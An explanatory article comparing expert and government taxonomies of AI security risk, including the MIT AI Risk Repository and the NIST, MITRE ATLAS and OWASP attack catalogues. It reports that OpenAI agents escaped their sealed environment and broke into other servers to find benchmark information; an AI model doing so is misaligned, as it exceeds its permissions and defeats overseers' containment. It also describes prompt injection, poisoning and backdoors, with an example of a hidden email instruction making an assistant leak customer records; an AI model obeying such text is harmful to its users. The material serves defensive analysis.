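# Categories of AI security risk: how expert and government lists compare

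## What counts as an AI security risk, and what agreement on categories means

AI security is protection against attack, crime and conflict that involve artificial intelligence (AI). It ranges from protecting a language model's files from theft to planning a country's defence against rivals with better AI. It overlaps with AI safety, the prevention of harm from AI generally, including accidents. Researchers, companies and governments have published many lists that sort the risks into categories, most of them since 2020. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which proposes another for use in audits, finds dozens of such lists, written on different principles for different readers. Two lists can share most of their headings and still cover different things, in part because they can mean different things by "security".

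### Four senses of "AI security"

The oldest sense of AI security is the protection of AI systems from attack. In data poisoning, for example, a spammer slips doctored messages into the examples an email filter learns from, and the filter then lets his messages through. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda from researchers at RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations, such problems occupied the early field, when machine learning models did narrow jobs inside larger systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) strictly defines AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Under this definition, every case involves an asset worth taking or damaging, an adversary who acts on purpose, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

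"AI security" can also refer to harm that people do with AI. For example, a fraudster might clone a daughter's voice to get money out of her father, without attacking any AI system. The British government had harm of this kind in mind when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and excludes bias and freedom of speech from its focus. Peter Kyle, the minister who announced the new name, said in the release that the institute's work would not change, although it was also getting a new team on criminal misuse.

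Harm done by AI without a person directing the attack is a newer security topic. In 2026, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI escaped from their sealed environment and broke into other organisations' servers to find information about a benchmark. Gekker and colleagues treat this sort of behaviour as a security matter, and in their agenda they call for threat models of AI systems that attack the infrastructure that hosts them.

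Lastly, the phrase can mean the security of a state in a world with powerful AI. For example, a government might order an air-defence system that takes twenty years to arrive, and a rival's AI might find a way round it in five years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which grew out of dozens of conversations with American national security leaders, argues that the United States cannot preserve its security on its present course. It calls for changes as large as those that produced deterrence doctrine, missile defence and civilian bunkers.

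One event can fit several senses. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a leading model, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, it has attacked an AI system and may have shifted the balance between two states. If it then uses the copy to write malware, it has also done harm with AI. Writers also combine the senses differently. The working definition of Gekker and colleagues covers the overlap of AI and cybersecurity, including protecting weights, measuring whether models make cyberattacks easier, and containing agents that may be malicious. A chatbot that helps a terrorist grow a pathogen falls outside that definition, yet biological weapons are among the first examples the British government gives.

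The boundary between AI security and AI safety is no clearer. Lin and colleagues draw it by intent, treating accidental failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems. In their example from cryptography, a sender computes a checksum, a short number derived from a message, to show whether noise on the line has garbled the text. An eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum, so guarding against her requires a code with a secret key. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, instead distinguish the fields by what each tries to protect. Safety work starts from the bad consequences of a failure, whereas security work starts from particular components or properties of a system, sometimes with less attention to the harm that follows.

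Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm, an idea he takes from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety deals with harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security with harm the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao wants a clear rule because Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both. A reviewer who reads about an *anquan* problem in a self-driving car may check the hazard analysis and never ask who could tamper with the software updates.

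Intent and direction classify the cloned-voice fraud differently, although everyone accepts the same facts about it. It is a security case by intent, because the fraudster acts on purpose, but a safety case by direction, because the harm runs outward from the system.

### How a taxonomy sorts, and why one risk moves

A taxonomy sorts things into named categories by some rule, stated or unstated. Its main practical use is comparison. Howard and Longstaff (1998) built one in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* because organisations were recording break-ins in their own terms, so nobody could combine or compare the records.

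Lists commonly sort AI risks by cause, actor, capability, type of harm or affected sector. Suppose criminals use a language model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Each way of sorting puts that event in a different category, alongside different risks.

| Sorting rule | Category of the hospital attack | Something else in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Deliberate human act | A spammer's poisoning of an email filter |
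| Actor | Organised criminals | Fraud with a cloned voice |
| Capability | Cyber-offence | A spy agency's use of a model to find software flaws |
| Type of harm | Death or injury | A faulty medical model that recommends a fatal dose |
| Affected sector | Health care | Diagnostic software that works worse for some patients |

The other risks in a category matter because whoever takes charge of the category will look for remedies that suit all of them. The attack looks like a job for the police if a list sorts risks by actor, and for hospital regulators if it sorts them by sector.

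Actual schemes are rarely so pure. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, classifies AI systems along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. The AI Vulnerability Database uses three: security, ethics and performance. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) includes both in its survey of schemes, and their categories don't correspond neatly.

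Mixing sorting rules within a single list also causes problems. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks from 74 published lists twice, by cause and by domain of harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) objected to an earlier version of this arrangement because one of the domains, the safety failures and limitations of AI systems, is as much a cause as a harm. It proposes separate taxonomies for harms and sources of risk.

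In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) argue that the rule for classifying things should depend on what the taxonomy's users need it for. For example, computer buyers who care about processing power need a classification based on features such as processor and memory, while those who care about what they can do with the machine need one based on user interface and how many applications it can run at once. The paper aims for useful taxonomies and holds that nobody can define a "best" or "correct" one. If that is right, a police force and a hospital regulator can keep quite different lists of AI risks without disagreeing.

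### Leaving nothing out, and letting nothing overlap

Purpose does not excuse every defect. Writers on classification usually apply two tests: the categories should together cover every case (they are exhaustive), and no case should fit more than one of them (they are mutually exclusive). Howard and Longstaff add that categories should be unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. Nickerson and colleagues write the two main tests into their formal definition of a taxonomy T:

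T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Each D is a dimension, such as "actor", and each C is one of at least two characteristics within it, such as "criminals" or "states". Every object must have exactly one characteristic in every dimension, so a dimension's characteristics must cover every object without overlapping.

A list can cover everything without overlap and still tell the reader almost nothing. One example is a list with only the categories "cyberattacks" and "everything else", provided that somebody has defined a cyberattack precisely. Making a complete list informative requires more specific categories, which tend to overlap. Howard and Longstaff found this in a popular list of 24 computer attacks that included both viruses and logic bombs (malicious code that waits for a trigger), since a virus may contain a logic bomb. Schemes with only three categories, such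 as corruption, leakage and denial of service, avoided most of the overlap, but Howard and Longstaff thought they gave limited insight.

AI lists show the same pattern. AIR 2024, a scheme drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies, has 314 types of risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* says these types can be traced clearly to the legal wording, but that sorting risks into so many is laborious. Slattery and colleagues found that many of the taxonomies they reviewed put completeness ahead of clear separation between categories. Their own causal scheme includes an "Other" option, which helps to keep the categories separate. When they coded whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, they put 21% of the risks in "Other", including those that arise from people and AI acting together. This is open about how many risks don't fit, but it means the scheme meets the tests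 of completeness and separation partly by setting the hard cases aside.

A better solution is to classify the parts of an event rather than the event as a whole. Real attackers combine methods, so Howard and Longstaff break an incident into attacker, tool, vulnerability, action, target, result and objective. The hospital attack would then have an entry for each part, and nobody would have to choose between "crime" and "health care". The drawback is a longer classification. Nickerson and colleagues warn that a taxonomy needs enough dimensions to tell its objects apart but few enough for a person to hold in mind, and that these needs can conflict.

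### One name for two risks, two names for one

Even a well-built taxonomy can mislead readers who compare it with another by matching words. Psychologists call the two possible errors the jingle fallacy and the jangle fallacy. The jingle fallacy is treating distinct things as one because they share a name. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* reports that a psychologist described this mistake more than 120 years ago. The jangle fallacy is treating one thing as two because it has two names. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates it with "grit" and "conscientiousness".

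Privacy is the standard AI example of one word being used for different risks. Slattery and colleagues point out that one framework uses it for models that leak sensitive information from their training data, while another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance. A developer can reduce leaks by cleaning the data, but limits on surveillance are a matter for legislators and courts. The two frameworks therefore don't agree on a risk just because both list privacy. Slattery and colleagues classify leaks under privacy and security, and malicious surveillance under misuse.

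Lists can use different terms for the same risk or the same term for different risks, and "misuse" causes both problems. Most writers use it interchangeably with "malicious use" for harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, so a list with one term and a list with the other may well agree. But Lin and colleagues also apply "misuse" to a model that gives wrong medical advice to a trusting patient, where nobody intends harm. "Systemic risk" also has one meaning in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international panel of scientists, and another in EU law.

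Better definitions would clear up much of this, but not all. Gekker and colleagues recommend glossaries and workshops on terminology, but caution that some differences in wording reflect different assumptions or goals. For example, a shared glossary would not settle whether a government's AI security institute should study bias.

### Three levels of agreement

The claim that experts agree on the categories of AI security risk can mean at least three things. They may agree on inclusion (which risks belong on the list), boundaries (where one category ends and another begins), or ranking (which risks matter most).

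Inclusion is the easiest to check, but a list may omit a risk for reasons other than doubting it. The British institute's decision not to focus on bias reflects its remit and does not imply that biased systems are harmless. Lists that include the same risk may also classify it differently. One panel may put AI-generated disinformation under misinformation, next to unintentional chatbot errors, while another puts it under malicious use, next to fraud. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it fits either domain in their scheme, and they had to choose the more relevant one for each entry.

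People who agree on the boundaries between categories may still rank them differently, and one list can produce different rankings depending on the criterion. Gekker and colleagues asked 14 workshop participants to score possible security measures for importance. They then calculated cost-effectiveness from those scores, seven other experts' estimates of difficulty, and how much attention each measure already gets. A national deterrence strategy ranked first for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Only two measures made both top tens: sharing information about incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. The group was small and ranked measures rather than risks, but two rankings of AI risks may likewise differ only because one group considered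 likelihood and the other severity.

Category boundaries can change a ranking even when no expert changes their mind. If ten experts each name the gravest risk, and six choose some form of cyberattack while four choose biological weapons, cyberattacks rank first. If cyberattacks are then split into attacks on power grids and thefts of data, with three votes each, biological weapons rank first.

Lists of AI security risks come from five kinds of source: literature reviews, which collect risks already described in print; technical catalogues, in which specialists record known ways to attack AI systems; surveys of experts; reports by scientific panels; and government texts such as laws and strategies. Researchers can use a survey to ask experts to rank risks, while a literature review mostly provides evidence about which risks are included and where the boundaries between categories lie. A government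 can decide inclusion, boundaries and ranking for its own officials.

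## A database of published risk lists

The AI Risk Repository is a database of risks copied from other people's lists. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland released it in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 documents. It held 1,725 risks from 74 documents when Slattery and colleagues described it in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. Each "risk" is one heading from one document, with its description and page number, so ten documents that warn about leaks of personal data supply ten entries. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many separate dangers exist, but readers can use the entries to count how many lists include a given danger.

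### Finding the documents

In April 2024 the team registered a plan for the review and searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language records that contained a term for AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search retrieved 17,288 records. To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks that applied across countries and industries. The team excluded documents that only repeated someone else's scheme, only explained how to assess risk, or covered a single category of risk.

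The last exclusion, which the team added after registering the plan, matters a good deal for security because a catalogue of attacks on AI systems covers only one category, however thorough it is. None of the 74 documents is such a catalogue. The team did not apply the rule strictly, however, and admitted one paper on harm to animals and another on groups of interacting AI systems, each of which covers only one of the Repository's categories.

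Two reviewers screened the records with ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions which records to show next. They first judged the same 23 records separately and agreed on 21. Each then labelled a random sample, and the program used the labels to move the most promising remaining records to the front of the queue. The reviewers planned to stop once they had met four conditions, including a run of 50 irrelevant records and the appearance of every paper on a short list of key works. One key paper never appeared because a bug had left it several thousand places down the queue. When the reviewers switched to a different model, both found it within the first two records. They noticed that this paper was missing because they knew to look for it, but they would not have noticed the absence of an obscure one. The second model and a final check of rejected records made such omissions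 less likely but still possible.

The reviewers then followed the references and citations of the papers they had kept, and asked authors and other experts what was missing. According to the paper's supplement, the original search supplied 21 of the 74 documents, references and citations supplied 13, and experts recommended the other 40. The recommended documents include two editions of the International AI Safety Report, the generative AI profile from the American standards agency NIST, and a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee. The team still takes suggestions for the Repository through a public form, but now accepts a smaller share of them. It accepted 22 of 44 between May 2024 and March 2025, and 9 of 78 from then until December 2025.

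### Fitting a scheme to the entries

Five of the authors copied the risks into a spreadsheet in the original wording. The team sorted them using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose the existing scheme that seems most suitable and try to place their data in it. They look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, revise the scheme to include them, and repeat until everything relevant has a place. Starting from an existing scheme is faster than building a new one, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it also imposes a particular perspective on documents written from other points of view.

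The team needed two schemes because the documents sorted risks in two ways. Some grouped them by how they come about, for example through human mistakes. Others listed hazards and harms, such as misinformation, without explaining their causes.

To classify causes, the team began with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which combines two stages (before and after deployment) with four ways an AI system can become dangerous: on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently. The coders found the term "cause" too vague because it seemed to include intention and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". After an expert reviewer objected that "actor" blurred the line between agents and tools, the team changed it to "entity".

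For harms, the team began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. It had six areas, and one author tried them on 100 entries. The taxonomy did not cover attacks on AI systems, systems that pursue their own goals, or companies that race each other to release products. The team added a seventh domain for the safety and failures of AI systems, and new subdomains in other domains. After another 100 entries, it added a subdomain for the welfare of AI systems. After the last 577, it split "AI pursuing its own goals", which mixed what a system does with what it is able to do, and created a separate subdomain called "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". It later added a subdomain for risks from several interacting AI systems, making 24 subdomains.

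One draft listed lethal autonomous weapons as a separate entry under system safety. The final scheme puts them under malicious use because people usually choose to deploy them, although according to the supplement they may also fail in unintended ways.

Weidinger's list of malicious uses covered disinformation, malicious code, fraud and surveillance, but not weapons. The Repository added categories for weapons, attacks on AI systems, misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that AI risks presented as objective result from human choices about what to name, measure and address. The supplement shows such choices draft by draft, which few lists do.

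### Sorting by cause

The causal classification asks three questions about each entry. Every question also has the answer "Other", which takes up the remaining share.

| Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | An AI system (42%) | A human (38%) |
| Intent: is the outcome one that the entity expected in pursuing a goal? | Intentional (35%) | Unintentional (35%) |
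| Timing: when does the risk arise? | Before deployment (13%) | After deployment (62%) |

The most common combination, at 18% of entries, is harm that a human causes intentionally after deployment. The second most common, at 14%, is harm that an AI system causes unintentionally after deployment. These correspond roughly to malicious use and malfunction.

The shares reflect how authors describe risks, because coders recorded each risk as its source presented it. The same problem can therefore get different codes. Suppose a program for sorting job applications rejects qualified women. The entity is human if the author blames the developer who chose the training data, and AI if the author writes that the model discriminates. Of the entries on unfair discrimination, 71% name an AI system as the cause and 13% name people. The 42% for AI systems is therefore not an estimate of how much harm they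 cause on their own.

The Repository also uses "intentional" more broadly than the security field does. Under Lin and colleagues' strict definition, AI security requires a deliberate attack, so the intent is an adversary's. In the Repository, an AI system can itself act intentionally, as it does in 51% of the entries on AI systems that pursue their own goals. Filtering the database by intent would therefore return entries about misaligned AI as well as entries about criminals.

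The low share of risks before deployment may deserve closer attention. Attackers poison training data while a model is being built, and 23% of the entries on attacks against AI systems concern risks before deployment, compared with 3% of those on cyberattacks and weapons. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems could hide threats that come from development itself. They also admit that the division between risks before and after deployment is crude, since companies repeatedly release, monitor and retrain models.

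### Sorting by domain

The domain classification has 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The domains may overlap, unlike the answers in the causal scheme. The coders assigned 1,506 of the 1,725 entries to domains. The last column gives the percentage of documents with at least one entry in each domain. The percentages exclude two of the 74 documents, including a report on a credit-risk model, because they contained no risk the team could classify.

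| Domain | Subdomains | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 Loss of privacy; 2.2 vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information; 3.2 pollution of the information ecosystem | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 73% |
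| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Too much trust in AI, and dangerous uses of it; 5.2 people's loss of control over their own decisions | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6.1 Centralised power; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 devalued human effort; 6.4 competitive dynamics; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 environmental harm | 77% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks | 78% |

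The lists look fairly similar at the domain level, since five of the seven domains appear in at least two-thirds of the documents. They agree much less on subdomains. The average document covers 8 of the 24, with a range from 1 to 20, and even the most common subdomain, unfair discrimination, appears in only 63% of documents. For example, two lists may both have a section on the safety of AI systems, but one may cover software that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions and the other software that resists being switched off.

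Low coverage can reflect a paper's narrow scope rather than disagreement. The two papers that cover only one subdomain, one on animals and the other on interacting systems, were each meant to treat a single subject. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* covers the most subdomains, 20, and was meant to be a broad reference for people who write standards. The Repository does not record why a risk is missing from a list.

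The rarest subdomains are AI welfare, which appears in two of the 74 documents (3%), and multi-agent risks, which appear in five (7%). All five documents that discuss multi-agent risks date from 2024 or 2025, whereas the full set goes back to 2016. The low count therefore partly reflects the age of the lists, since a list from 2020 is poor evidence of what its writers would now say about software agents that bargain or collude with one another. One of the two documents that cover AI welfare is a taxonomy of systemic risks whose authors include Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery, both members of the Repository's team.

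### Where security appears

Only one domain has "security" in its name, and it covers only attacks on AI systems and loss of privacy. Harm that people do with AI is mostly in domain 4 instead, and harm by AI acting without direction is in domain 7. Rivalry between states, which worries defence planners, falls partly under competitive dynamics in domain 6. That subdomain includes military arms races and appears in 21% of documents. Five subdomains are most directly related to security.

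| Subdomain | Documents that include it | Entries that name a human cause | Entries that name an AI cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them | 34% | 78% | 5% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 72% | 11% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 76% | 14% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 8% | 74% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 7% | 90% |

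A reader who searches the domain names for "security" will therefore find attacks on AI systems, which only a third of the documents discuss, but miss cyberattacks and weapons, which more documents include than any other subdomain except unfair discrimination. The figure for attacks probably understates professional attention to them, because the database excludes documents that cover only one category, including the specialists' own catalogues.

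The causal classification is a partial remedy, because users can filter for entries in which a human causes harm on purpose. This returns 69% of the entries on attacks against AI systems and 75% of those on cyberattacks and weapons. But it returns only 1% of the entries in each of 7.1 and 7.2, so it leaves out nearly all the entries on AI systems that are dangerous in themselves.

The five subdomains also overlap. Suppose a terrorist tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen. The trick is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, which the supplement lists under 2.2. The terrorist's plan falls under 4.2, and the model's knowledge of pathogens under 7.2. If an AI system used the same knowledge for its own ends, the case would fall under 7.1. A coder chooses one subdomain per entry, so the choice depends on the source's wording. Concerns about the same catastrophe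 may be counted under 4.2 if the source describes terrorists and under 7.2 if it describes what models can do. Part of the gap between 60% and 26% may therefore be a difference in emphasis.

### What the counts cannot show

A risk that appears in many lists is not necessarily grave or likely. The Repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how one risk might set off another. An expert who reviewed an early draft suggested adding severity and probability because policymakers would want them, but the team left this for later work. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that some of the same researchers have since surveyed 272 experts, who rated the 24 subdomains. Only twelve of the 74 documents define "risk", and their definitions differ. They most often define it as some combination of probability and severity,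 but two define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and another as a bad outcome together with the faults that led to it.

The 74 documents are not independent opinions. Twenty are narrative surveys of earlier literature and seven are systematic reviews, so they collect risks that others had already named. Another 32 do not explain their method in any detail. Three of the documents come from Weidinger and colleagues, and one of these had more than 1,100 citations by November 2025. The database also holds two versions of the same industry safety benchmark, so a risk that appears in both is counted twice. The team built its domains from one of the Weidinger papers and then measured how well all three cover them, which is somewhat circular. Documents must propose their own classification to be included, which keeps out plain copies, but a document with borrowed headings can still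 get in.

The shares also change as the collection grows. In the first version, authors attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to people. After the addition of 31 documents, the figures were 42% and 38%. The share of documents that mention disinformation and surveillance rose from 41% to 51%, and the share that mention dangerous capabilities rose from 20% to 26%. The additions came in three batches, in December 2024, April 2025 and December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). These changes may reflect what people were writing about in those years, or only which papers experts happened to recommend.

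The team also excluded documents in languages other than English because it lacked the means to find and translate them. Lead authors in the United States and Britain account for 36 of the 74 documents. China accounts for 11, more than any remaining country, but all of them are in English. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so someone has to choose between the two before a Chinese list can enter the database. The Repository is therefore weak evidence on whether Chinese and Western experts divide the subject differently.

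Other people might sort the entries differently. One person extracted the risks from each document, and one person classified each entry, taking doubtful cases to the team. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether coders outside the team can use the categories consistently, and they recommend that someone do so. The closest evidence comes from a related task, a tracker run by the same team in which a language model classifies reports of real AI incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. How reassuring this is depends on how often experts agree, and the article with the details has not yet been published.

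Even so, the categories are spreading. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, applies them automatically to its records. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from the MIT AI Risk Repository, describes the team's work with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to map more than 1,000 governance documents to a set of taxonomies that includes AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* matches more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks to the risks they address. Shared headings make this material easier to compare, but future lists may resemble one another because they started from the same 24 subdomains, and later reviewers could mistake that for independent agreement.

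Users of the scheme also rely on different editions. The AI Incident Database describes the older one, which has 23 subdomains and no multi-agent risks. The numbering also differs between sources. In the *Patterns* paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the Repository's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses them. A crosswalk (a table that matches the categories of one scheme to those of another) based only on the numbers would therefore wrongly match fraud with cyberattacks and weapons.

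## Technical lists of attacks on AI systems

The AI Risk Repository puts attacks on AI systems in a single subdomain, 2.2, and its rules excluded the specialist catalogues of these attacks. The best-known catalogues come from three organisations. NIST, the American standards agency, has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a database of attackers' methods. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the ten most serious risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and has a separate top ten for AI agents. All these catalogues cover AI security in its narrowest sense, the protection of AI systems themselves.

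### The main kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, mentions altered stop signs that vision systems misread as speed-limit signs. Data poisoning, such as a spammer's attack on an email filter, happens earlier, while the model is still learning from examples. Poisoning can make a model worse at everything or plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

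Privacy attacks extract information that a model's owner meant to keep private. An attacker might work out whether a certain patient's record was in a hospital's training data, or recover parts of the data itself. NIST also counts copying a model through repeated queries as a privacy attack, although the victim is usually a company that loses its property.

Prompt injection is specific to language models. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Attackers can type the text themselves (direct injection) or leave it in a web page or email that the model will later read for someone else (indirect injection). In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with something the victim gets from a third party, such as a ready-made model or a software library.

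These classes overlap because poisoning is a method of attack that can be delivered through the supply chain, as when someone gives away a model with a hidden backdoor. NIST's index therefore lists model poisoning under three headings, with a different identification number under each.

### Literature, incidents and votes

Six people from NIST, Northeastern University, the technology company Cisco, and the American and British governments' AI institutes wrote the NIST taxonomy, drawing on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. The taxonomy can therefore include an attack that a researcher has shown to work but no criminal has tried. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The index is organised mostly by goal: stopping a system working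 (availability), making it give wrong results (integrity), extracting information (privacy) or, with generative AI only, getting round its owner's restrictions (misuse). It also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, which are a route rather than a goal.

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The main categories in ATLAS, called tactics, are an attacker's goals at each stage of an operation, from gathering information about the target to stealing or destroying something. Each tactic has techniques, the ways of achieving it. The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The two exceptions are getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it. So an attack on an AI system mostly proceeds like an attack on any other computer system.

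Entries are based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, specialists who attack a system with permission. Companies supply many of the entries. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits sixteen firms, five of them banks, with contributing to the latest phase of a project that began in 2024. Outsiders can also submit entries.

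According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique has also been graded since September 2025 on the strength of the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" is the middle grade, and "realized" means that real attackers have used it. A technique graded "feasible" may still have been used in real attacks. Phishing with deepfakes has that grade in the July 2026 data, but its entry cites several reported frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

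OWASP's lists depend much more on opinion. For the third edition of its LLM list, published in August 2026, practitioners voted on which risks mattered most. OWASP then checked the vote against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security company Invicti, reports that the vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

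The practitioner vote and the incident record sometimes differed sharply. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation (false or misleading output that somebody relies on) ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and it finished seventh.

OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That is plausible, but the count would look the same if practitioners had overrated the danger. Vulnerability databases also record mainly flaws in products, so a successful injection against one company's chatbot may never appear there. The incident data can't be used to distinguish between these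 explanations, and with three-quarters of the weight on the vote, prompt injection stayed first.

### Where each list files prompt injection

| List | Place of prompt injection | Sorting rule |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse; indirect injection also has its own entry under the first three | Attacker's goal |
| MITRE ATLAS | A single technique with direct, indirect and triggered forms | Attacker's method and the stage of the attack |
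| OWASP list for LLM applications | First of the ten risks | Weakness in the application, ranked mostly by vote |
| OWASP list for agents | No entry of its own, but part of several, including the hijacking of an agent's goals | What goes wrong when the model can act |

Suppose an attacker emails a company a message containing a hidden instruction, and the company's AI assistant reads it and sends customer records to the attacker. Under NIST's scheme, this is indirect prompt injection, and it falls under privacy because the attacker wanted information. If the attacker had wanted to disable the assistant, the same technique would fall under availability. An analyst using ATLAS would record a sequence of steps: an indirect injection to get in, the use of the assistant's email tool, and the theft of the records. This is close to Howard and Longstaff's advice to classify the parts of an event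 instead of the whole.

The case fits three categories on OWASP's LLM list. The method was prompt injection, the result was sensitive information disclosure (second on the list), and the assistant had excessive agency (third) because it could send email without asking anyone. This overlap may be one more reason for prompt injection's low incident count, since the analysts may have counted some thefts that began with an injected prompt as disclosures.

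The lists agree that prompt injection belongs, but they differ over how to classify it. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared 52 case studies from ATLAS with the OWASP LLM list and found "substantial but uneven alignment". Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the ATLAS cases. The OWASP list did not capture what attackers do to prepare, which makes sense because it lists weaknesses in an application, and the application's developers can't fix an attacker's research. OWASP's own *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and the EU AI Act.

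### How agents changed the lists

NIST finished its current edition in March 2025, and the section on agent security takes up less than a page. MITRE and OWASP have revised their lists a good deal since then.

MITRE added a set of techniques for attacks on agents in September 2025. In October it added a new tactic, lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one part of a system to another. According to the entry, agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. In November MITRE added triggered prompt injection, in which malicious text sits in the victim's system until a user's action or some other event sets it off. ATLAS had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 and, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, about 170 by May 2026. MITRE (2026) also investigated attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that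 acts without continuous human supervision, and mapped them to ATLAS to find the techniques attackers depended on most.

In December, OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. The LLM list covers models that are one component of an application, while the agent list covers models that can act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. Zenity, a security company whose employee co-leads the 2026 LLM list, gives the example of a malicious instruction that may produce a foolish answer in a chat window but can cause a model with access to a mailbox to send private data to a stranger.

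The LLM list also moved in this direction. Excessive agency (an application that gives a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs) rose from sixth place to third, and in this case the vote matched the incidents. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images or sound, and instructions that an agent stores in its memory and follows in later sessions. OWASP now tells developers to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model and to limit what the model can reach when that happens.

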